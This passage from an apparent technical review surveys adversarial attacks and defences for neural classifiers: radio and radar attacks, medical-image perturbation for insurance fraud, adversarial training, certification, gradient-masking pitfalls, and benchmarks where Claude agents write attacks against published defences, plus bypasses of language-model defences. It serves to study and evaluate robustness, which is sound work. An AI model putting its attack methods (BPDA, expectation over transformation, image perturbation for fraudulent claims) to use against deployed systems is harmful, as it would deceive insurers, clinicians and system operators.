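Noise and errors in timing or frequency can weaken a perturbation sent by radio before it reaches the classifier. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that a perturbation designed for one receiver didn't work on another, because the signal changes differently on its way to each. A perturbation designed for all the receivers together fooled them all. Wong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that attacks borrowed from other fields were of limited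 concern for radio systems in use. They expected a sender would have to make the perturbation so strong that it interfered with the message.

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with two real radios 4 to 16 feet apart. They prepared perturbations in advance for whole classes of signal, since computing a new one for every signal would take too long. The perturbations lowered the classifier's accuracy substantially, while random noise of the same strength and shuffled versions of the perturbations had little effect. Compared with equally strong noise, the perturbations raised the bit error rate by less than 1%.

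Over the distances tested, the received signal weakened by 11.8 decibels, but the classifier's accuracy on attacked signals changed by less than one point. This is evidence against the conclusion of Wong and colleagues, at least over a few metres. But the set-up favoured the attack. The researchers had full access to the classifier, and a cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which removed one of the frequency errors that separate radios would have. They also didn't test any defences.

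### Recognising movement by radar

Radar can also recognise what a person is doing. An object moving towards the radar at speed v raises the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 5 centimetres, an arm approaching at 1 metre per second raises it by 40 hertz. A walking person's arms, legs and body move at different speeds, and together they produce a changing pattern called the micro-Doppler signature.

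Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, used 1,752 real recordings of six activities, including walking, drinking and falling. Each recording was labelled with the activity the person had performed, so nobody had to read the pattern by eye. They trained two networks on Doppler-time images, which show how the speeds change over time. They then tried a second format, the cadence-velocity diagram, which shows how often each speed recurs but not when it occurs.

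| Input format and network | Unaltered | Worst small shift in time | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler-time, network A | 86% | 76% | 0% |
| Doppler-time, network B | 89% | 77% | 0% |
| Cadence-velocity, network A | 88% | 85% | 58% |
| Cadence-velocity, network B | 85% | 86% | 27% |

The shift in time can happen without an attacker, because a recording can easily start a fraction of a second earlier or later. Both networks also tended to classify a recording of someone picking up an object as "walking" when the researchers shifted the speeds in it. They seem to have learned to associate walking with movement towards or away from the radar, a cue that would fail for someone on a treadmill.

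The second format made the networks less sensitive to timing and harder to attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Part of the gain under PGD may come from how the group measured it, since the same numerical perturbation budget corresponds to different changes in the radar signal in the two formats. The attacks were digital changes to the processed recordings, and whether a person or a second transmitter could cause such changes is an open question.

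### Medical images and the motive to alter them

In medicine, a digital attack is more realistic, because the person who would gain from it may already control the image file. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument. Some American doctors and hospitals already exaggerate diagnoses or choose billing codes that pay more when they submit claims to insurers. If an insurer uses an algorithm to check whether an image justifies a treatment, someone submitting a claim could alter the image until it passes the check. The attacker needn't break into anything or harm a patient directly, and each approved claim brings in money.

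One example is a photograph of a harmless mole that a network classifies as benign. After a perturbation too faint to notice, the network classifies the mole as malignant, which could justify an insurer paying for its removal. A specialist looking at the altered picture would have no reason to change the diagnosis, so a specialist's judgment is still a usable standard in medicine, but it protects the insurer only if a specialist checks the picture.

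Finlayson and other colleagues had tested the technical part of the argument in 2018, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They attacked networks that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in pictures of skin. With full access to the networks, PGD reversed nearly every correct answer. They also covered part of each image with a computed patch and, as a control, with a patch taken from a real medical image. The control patches did far less damage, so hiding part of the picture doesn't explain the effect of the computed ones.

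These digital tests on research models show that the attack is possible, not that anyone has used it for fraud. Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the equipment records it, so that an investigator could check whether the file had changed. This would reveal a perturbation added later, but not a change made to the scene before the camera recorded it.

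## Training and proof as defences

Adversarial training and certification both try to make a network harder to fool, whereas a stored fingerprint can only reveal that someone has changed an image file. In adversarial training, developers attack a network throughout its training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Certification proves that no change up to a stated size can alter a particular answer. Adversarially trained networks score much higher, but a better attack may lower their scores later. No attack can overturn a correct proof, although proofs for image networks usually cover only very small changes.

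### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search for the worst perturbation inside the ordinary search for good parameters:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If the value in square brackets is small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation can change the label. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack. One training step then goes as follows:

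1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image from a random starting point. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels, with a budget of 8.
3. Compute the slope of the loss for every parameter, using the attacked images and the original labels.
4. Nudge the parameters to lower the loss, discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

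The attack has to start again each time because the network has changed. Changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, but the third step leaves this effect out. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies the omission when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, since ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

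Adversarial training takes much more compute than ordinary training. Each attack step takes less compute than an ordinary training step because it needs gradients for the pixels but not for the parameters, but many attack steps are needed. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for training a whole network.

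### What it changes in the network

A linear model shows how adversarial training affects the weights. Each weight helps the model classify inputs, but it also lets the attacker shift the score by the budget times the weight's size. Suppose the budget is 0.03 and a model can use two cues to tell cats from dogs. The cue for pointed ears is typically 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, while the cue for fine grain is typically 0.01 and −0.01. With a weight of 1 on each, the ears typically move the score 0.5 towards the correct answer and the grain moves it only 0.01, but the attacker can use either cue to move it back by 0.03. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight on the grain, a non-robust feature, towards zero.

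Deep networks need more capacity to resist adversarial examples than to classify ordinary images. A simple boundary may separate the training images but cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, so a robust boundary has to bend around the boxes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

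The attack used in training also has to be strong enough. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle only that narrow set of examples and were not robust to PGD. With smaller budgets, FGSM can be adequate.

Too much training can also make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images jumped after 100 passes through the data, when the training procedure first reduced its step size, and then fell as training continued. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and they can limit it by stopping training early or adding more images.

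Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much extra images help a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how to combine information from them. With only the real CIFAR-10 training images, the network had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. When an image generator supplied nine out of ten training images, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. The gain may be unusually large because transformers need more data than convolutional networks, but it shows that a shortage of data can lower both scores.

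### TRADES

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced a widely used variant called TRADES. It starts from a simple sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary. In the invented test run of 1,000 images, the model got 100 wrong before the attack and another 540 after it, so its natural error was 10% and its boundary error was 54%. Its robust error, the sum of the two, was 64%.

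TRADES has a separate term for each part. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the version for neural networks, which in simplified form is

loss(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the network's list of confidences for the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two such lists are. The KL term doesn't use the correct label, and β sets how much it counts. Suppose a network is 90% confident that a picture shows a dog and 10% that it shows a cat, and an attack changes this to 60% and 40%. If the picture does show a dog, the first term is about 0.11 and the KL term about 0.23. With β at 5, the second part of the loss is about ten times the first, so training mostly works on making the answer steadier.

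Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy against attacks on which earlier defences had reached at most 47%. Raising β is supposed to increase robustness while lowering clean accuracy, but robustness doesn't always improve. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%, peaking at β = 3.

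### The best scores so far

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 of its models. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. It uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network after training, and has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, with 73.71% robust accuracy.

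The ranking is a little out of date, since its newest model is from 2024. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer has a robust accuracy of 74.97%, nearly matching the leader, and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has a robust accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack. Attacks that most people would barely notice still mislead the best networks on about a quarter of these small pictures.

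The usual budget on ImageNet is 4/255. Reznik and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3% for Swin-L, a large transformer. They measured the robust accuracy on 1,000 images, so chance could move it by about three points either way. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, which follows a 5,000-image protocol, a Swin-L has a robust accuracy of 59.6%.

Wang and colleagues' own best network does much better, with a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0%. It has about a billion parameters, and its training data included more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computing needed, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with only one or two attack steps, then trained briefly on full-sized pictures with three. Training still took about 12 times as much computing as it did for the previous best network. They estimate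 that using full-sized pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

An adversarially trained image encoder can also partly protect a multimodal model. In one test from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder scored 75.5 on unaltered pictures and 26.3 under attack at 8/255. With the best adversarially trained encoder, the scores were 72.4 and 45.3.

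### What more computing can buy

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict how far larger networks and datasets could go. They trained eight sizes of convolutional network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The test loss fitted this scaling law:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the loss that more scale can't remove. Better generated images lower both B and E.

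The law showed that the previous best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

The group predicts that, in the long run, robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to its estimate for people, even with unlimited computing and perfect generated images. Reaching the human estimate would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations to train the group's best network.

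A prediction that far beyond the data is rough. It also covers only one dataset, one family of networks and one training method, and Wu and colleagues have since scored higher with a different design. The law is good evidence that enlarging these networks won't solve the problem, but it is of little use for predicting what a new method could achieve. Part of the predicted ceiling also comes from attacked pictures that no longer fit their original label.

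### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks, so readers can't tell how accurate the same design would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that accuracy for nearly all of the 186 models. The table gives average accuracies and the average gap from a matching network with ordinary training. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

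| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in clean accuracy | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

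On CIFAR-10, a gap of 7.6 points means that the error rate on unaltered pictures more than doubles, from about 5% to 12.5%. A fielded network makes these extra errors in everyday use, even if no one attacks it.

The averages are approximate. For about half the models, Bunzel couldn't find a figure for exactly the same design and used a related one. The ordinary accuracies also come from published papers with different training recipes. But a more controlled comparison gives a similar result. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained the same designs on ImageNet both ways and found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points.

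Recent networks do better than these averages, which include models from as far back as 2018. Wu and colleagues' network reaches 95.76% on CIFAR-10, about what an ordinary convolutional network achieved a few years earlier. But the best ordinary models reach 99.5%, so whether the loss of accuracy has nearly disappeared depends on which ordinary network a buyer could have used instead.

### Is the price unavoidable?

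Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some of the loss of accuracy is inherent, using an example much like this one. One strong cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Another 10,000 weak cues each average 0.03 in the direction of the correct label, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Added together, the weak cues average 300 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of only 100, so a model that uses them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak cue by 0.06 towards the wrong label turns the 300 into −300, and the model is almost always wrong. A model that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

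Neither more data nor better training can avoid this choice, because the weak cues do predict the label and the attacker can reverse them. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in an example with these numbers, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. A line is divided into stripes that alternate between two classes, each as wide as the maximum distance an attacker can move a point. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can always fool it by moving a point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

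In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that real pictures aren't arranged like this. They measured several common image collections and found that pictures from different classes were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart. If so, the boxes of allowed perturbations around a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog never overlap. A classifier could give every point in a box the label of the picture at its centre, and would then be perfectly accurate and robust on those pictures. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from training methods that fail to find such a classifier.

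The reply shows that a suitable classifier exists for the pictures in the collection, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Distances between collected pictures are also weak evidence about the classes as a whole. A few tens of thousands of pictures, each with thousands of pixel values, will usually be far apart even if some possible picture of a cat is very close to some possible picture of a dog. About 280 attacked pictures led both Bartoldson and colleagues' network and most of their raters to the same wrong answer, which suggests that a few pictures do lie within 8/255 of another class.

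Those pictures make up under 3% of the test set, much less than most of the gaps in Bunzel's table. Several methods have also raised clean and robust accuracy together, which would be impossible if networks had already reached an unavoidable limit. Wu and colleagues did this with generated images, and Wang and colleagues did it with web pictures. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a small gain from changing only the training method, which raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. Much of the current loss in accuracy is probably avoidable, though some of it may not be.

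### Proof by intervals

Certifying a linear model only requires dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights. The 0.033 calculated earlier for the three-input model is such a certificate, because changing each input by less than that cannot alter the answer.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact from conservative methods of certifying deep networks. Exact methods determine whether an adversarial example exists. Conservative methods either certify that none exists or decline to, and they may decline even when none exists. At the time, exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, so larger networks needed conservative ones.

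Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest conservative methods. It replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then works out the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. For example, a small network might have two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron adds the inputs, and the second neuron subtracts input two from input one. Both use ReLU, which has no effect here because none of the values is negative. The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 0.5, and a positive score means label A.

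| Quantity | Unaltered | Range with a budget of 0.1 | Range with a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Second input | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| First neuron | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Second neuron | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Score | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

With a budget of 0.05, the score's whole range is positive, so the label can't change and the method gives a certificate. With a budget of 0.1, the range includes negative scores, so it gives no certificate.

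No attack with a budget of 0.1 would actually succeed. When both neurons are active, the first input cancels out and the score is 0.5 less than twice the second input, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The method did not detect this because it treated the neurons separately. A score of −0.1 would require the first input to be 0.5 for one neuron and 0.7 for the other at the same time.

In a deep network this kind of overestimate grows from layer to layer, until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Developers can keep the ranges narrow by including the worst end of each one in the training loss, but this also limits what the network can learn. Other designs limit how much each layer can amplify a change. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022) reported a certified accuracy of 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with such a design. Certified accuracy is the share of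 pictures that a model both labels correctly and has a certificate for. The best adversarially trained network keeps a far higher accuracy under attack, 75%, but that figure is not proven.

### Proof by adding noise

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size or design, because it uses only their answers. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the network's most common answer. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

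Suppose the network answers "dog" for a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker then changes the picture by δ, which moves all the copies with it. The final answer is still "dog" as long as more than half of the copies get that label. To guarantee this for any network with the same p, Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case:

1. The network that loses the most "dog" answers has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Each copy's label then depends only on how far the copy lies in the direction of δ.
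2. Since a share p of the copies lies on the "dog" side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it.
3. The attack moves the centre of the copies towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 length of the change. The share of "dog" answers falls to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).
4. That share stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary.

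The answer therefore can't change for any perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. After a change of length 1, at least 63% of the copies would still get the label "dog". Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from this information alone, because the worst-case network would change its answer just beyond R.

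In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. If the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "dog", p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23. With 100,000 copies, R is only about 1.9. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and a large radius requires running the network many times on a single picture.

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show the effect:

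| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 71% at radius 0.5 by using an image generator to remove most of the noise from the picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

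Whether a radius of 1.16 is large depends on how the attacker spreads the change across the picture. It covers changing a single value from black to white, which has a length of 1. If the attacker changes every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by the same amount, the length is √150,528, or about 388, times that amount, so the certificate covers only 1.16/388 per value, or about 0.76 of a brightness level. Covering the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value would take a radius of about 6.1. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, σ would have to be about 1.6, so the typical noise would be larger than the whole range from black to white.

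Smoothing with different noise can help against other kinds of change to the input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify regions of other shapes, but also a series of results that show limits on what smoothing can achieve.

### Changes that the budget leaves out

An ℓ2 certificate of 1.16 doesn't cover moving a picture sideways by one pixel. If a picture 224 pixels high has a sharp vertical edge between black and white from top to bottom, the shift changes 224 pixels by the full range in each of three colours. That change has a length of √672, or about 26, although a person would see the same picture. Adding a sticker that covers 1% of the picture and changes each value there by half the range makes a change of length about 19. Neither change necessarily misleads the network, but the certificate doesn't guarantee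 that it won't.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. It can show that an X-ray model would give the same diagnosis after any tiny change, even if the model relies on the hospital's metal marker. A certificate can still be useful for a fielded tool when nobody knows an input's correct label. If an attacker has already altered a picture by less than the certified radius, the certificate for the altered picture guarantees that the model would have given the original the same label.

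Adversarial training has similar but less sharp limits. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell abruptly when attacks slightly exceeded that budget. But protection can extend to attacks not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against ℓ∞ attacks, and it kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 2.

Training on one kind of change is less likely to protect a network against another kind when the two are very different. Training the radar networks on pixel attacks, for example, gave them almost no protection against added reflectors.

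## How a claim of robustness is tested

Without a certificate, a robust accuracy figure is based on attacks that failed. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack was too weak to find one, and the reported result is the same either way. For example, Pang's network withstood one part of AutoAttack but not another.

One successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but the claim remains unproven however many attacks fail. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a 2022 paper, compares a defence to a theorem and the test of that defence to a proof, because it is easier to write a wrong proof than a correct one.

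### Rounding away the gradient

Suppose a developer tries to protect the three-input model by rounding every input to one decimal place before the model computes its usual score, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.3. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) still scores 0.2 and gets label A. But raising the first input from 0.60 to 0.61 no longer changes the score, because 0.61 rounds to 0.6. Small changes to the other inputs have no effect either, so every slope is zero. PGD starting from this input never moves, so a test with a budget of 0.06 finds no adversarial example.

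An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the slopes. They are then 2, −3 and 1 again, and moving each input by 0.06 in the worst direction gives (0.54, 0.36, 0.14). The model rounds this to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which scores

2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4

and the label is B. Without rounding, the same change would have lowered the score only to −0.16. Rounding does protect this input against budgets below 0.05, because the input sits in the middle of a rounding step, but inputs near the edge of a step get less protection.

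This is gradient masking. The model has no useful slopes for an attack to follow, but the adversarial examples are still there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes and a way round each:

- Rounding and similar operations leave slopes that are zero or wrong. The attacker runs the real model forwards, rounding included, but replaces the rounding with something smooth when computing the slopes. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
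- A defence that changes the input at random produces different slopes each time. The attacker averages them over many random draws, using expectation over transformation, the method behind the printed turtle.
- A defence that passes the input through a very long chain of calculations can make the slopes vanish or explode. The attacker uses BPDA here too, or rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

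### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine lacked certificates and were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The table shows four of the seven.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
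|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Resize and pad the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Transform the picture, for example by rounding, compressing or rebuilding it | over 60% | 0% |
| Move the picture towards more probable ones with an image generator | 46% | 9% |

The first defence made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept about half the pictures correct at the same budget. With the defence added, the network trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one. The original test had given a warning of this, because adversarial examples made on another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

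The two defences that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims made for either, though one claim was for only 16% accuracy against perturbations up to half the usual maximum size.

Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The share of papers that did this rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them without new techniques, although the developers of almost all had reported adaptive tests. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

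One of the thirteen, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If two values are 5.0 and 4.9 and the layer keeps one, a tiny change to the input can make the second overtake the first, and the output jumps. The slopes don't capture such jumps, which explains why AutoAttack's random squares did better against Xiao's network than its gradient attacks.

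Other tests failed because their attacks used the wrong objective. Some used a loss that could reach its maximum without changing the network's label, so even a perfect search might have found no adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues often did better against defences that try to detect altered pictures by choosing an ordinary picture from another class and changing the input until one of the network's internal layers responded to both in nearly the same way. A detector that relies on that layer then has little to distinguish the altered picture from an ordinary one.

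The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, although they dropped none after seeing the results. The failure of all thirteen is therefore not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. The 2018 group covered every paper that met its criteria at one conference, so its seven out of nine is better evidence of how common the problem was at the time.

The problem has since recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

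### A bug in the test

SABRE, a defence accepted at a top computer-security conference in 2024, processes each picture before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against SABRE, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to one line of the test code.

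That line applied BPDA to SABRE's processing step. BPDA helps when a step has no useful slopes, but this one had them, so the test replaced good slopes with worse ones. When Carlini removed the line, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, it fell below 5% with the original seven attack steps and to 0% with a hundred.

The developers changed the defence three times, and Carlini broke each version:

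- The second version added rounding, with a substitute slope that was meant to be smooth but pointed away from the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, an attack with BPDA succeeded every time.
- The third rounded values inside the defence to eight levels, which made the slopes zero. It appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and had 0% when Carlini left out the rounding during the search and put it back for the final test.
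- The fourth had no rounding, but PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini made PGD step in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 4%.

A careful reader could have suspected a fault without seeing any code. The original paper reported 92.66% accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, half the brightness range. With that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. On a speech-command dataset, the model was also more accurate under a 20-step attack (95.68%) than without one (83.57%).

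### The steps of a sound test

Most of the following steps come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide by researchers who had broken many defences and built some.

1. State the threat model precisely enough for an experiment to contradict the claim, for example "90% accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker with full access". The attacker should know how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the model.
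2. Run standard attacks, such as PGD and AutoAttack. FGSM alone is too weak. PGD needs enough steps that doubling them doesn't help. A picture should count as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack fools half the pictures and a second fools the other half, each reports 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 0%.
3. Write an adaptive attack. The tester asks which part of the defence is stopping the standard attacks, then changes the loss or the slopes to get past it. SABRE's developers treated AutoAttack as adaptive, but it runs the same way on every model, and Croce and Hein describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks.
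4. Raise the budget. Accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach zero, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture. If it levels off above zero, the attack is at fault.
5. Compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. The first kind has more information and should do better on nearly every picture. If random squares, examples transferred from another network or plain noise succeed where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading.
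6. Let outsiders try, and give them the code and the trained model. When Athalye and colleagues examined the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

A defence can pass all of this and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about five common signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one. Developers, particularly those working on defences that add random noise, had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, but the signs don't cover every case.

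*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes checking the attack more directly, by planting adversarial examples in the defended model and seeing whether the attack finds them. If the attack misses examples known to exist, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the model is robust. The paper estimates that this check could have exposed eleven of thirteen weak tests in published work.

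Outside testers also make mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a recent defence and found very little robustness, though the defence's gradients looked meaningful to people. The paper also warns that adaptive attacks can contain bugs. Such bugs usually make a defence look stronger than it is, which is a reason to have more than one outside group test it.

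### AI agents as attackers

Expert attackers are scarce, and testing each defence takes them time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work. An agent receives a defence's code and the paper describing it, and has to write a program that produces pictures the defence gets wrong.

To collect defences for their preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that described clearly different defences and had public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software. That left 46 papers, with 51 implementations. This is a poor result for the sixth step above, though it doesn't mean the other papers were wrong. The group added 24 textbook defences from a self-study course, which use ideas from real papers but have short, clean code.

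| Agents | Textbook defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

These figures come from the 2025 conference version. The two Claude models did almost equally well on the textbook defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones as the other model, so success on textbook defences is a poor guide to success on research code.

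Some of the real defences already had published attacks, which might have been in the models' training data. But giving a model the relevant attack paper didn't improve its results much, so memorisation probably explains little of the score. A successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that the defence itself is weak, because some of the implementations may be simplified or badly tuned.

The benchmark's public record of runs lists no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and there seem to be no published results for the models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence concerns attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), a Claude agent repeatedly rewrote and tested an attack algorithm. Its versions beat existing algorithms with automatically tuned settings, and by version 82 they reached a loss ten times lower. Agents of late 2026 would probably break more than 37% of the real image defences.

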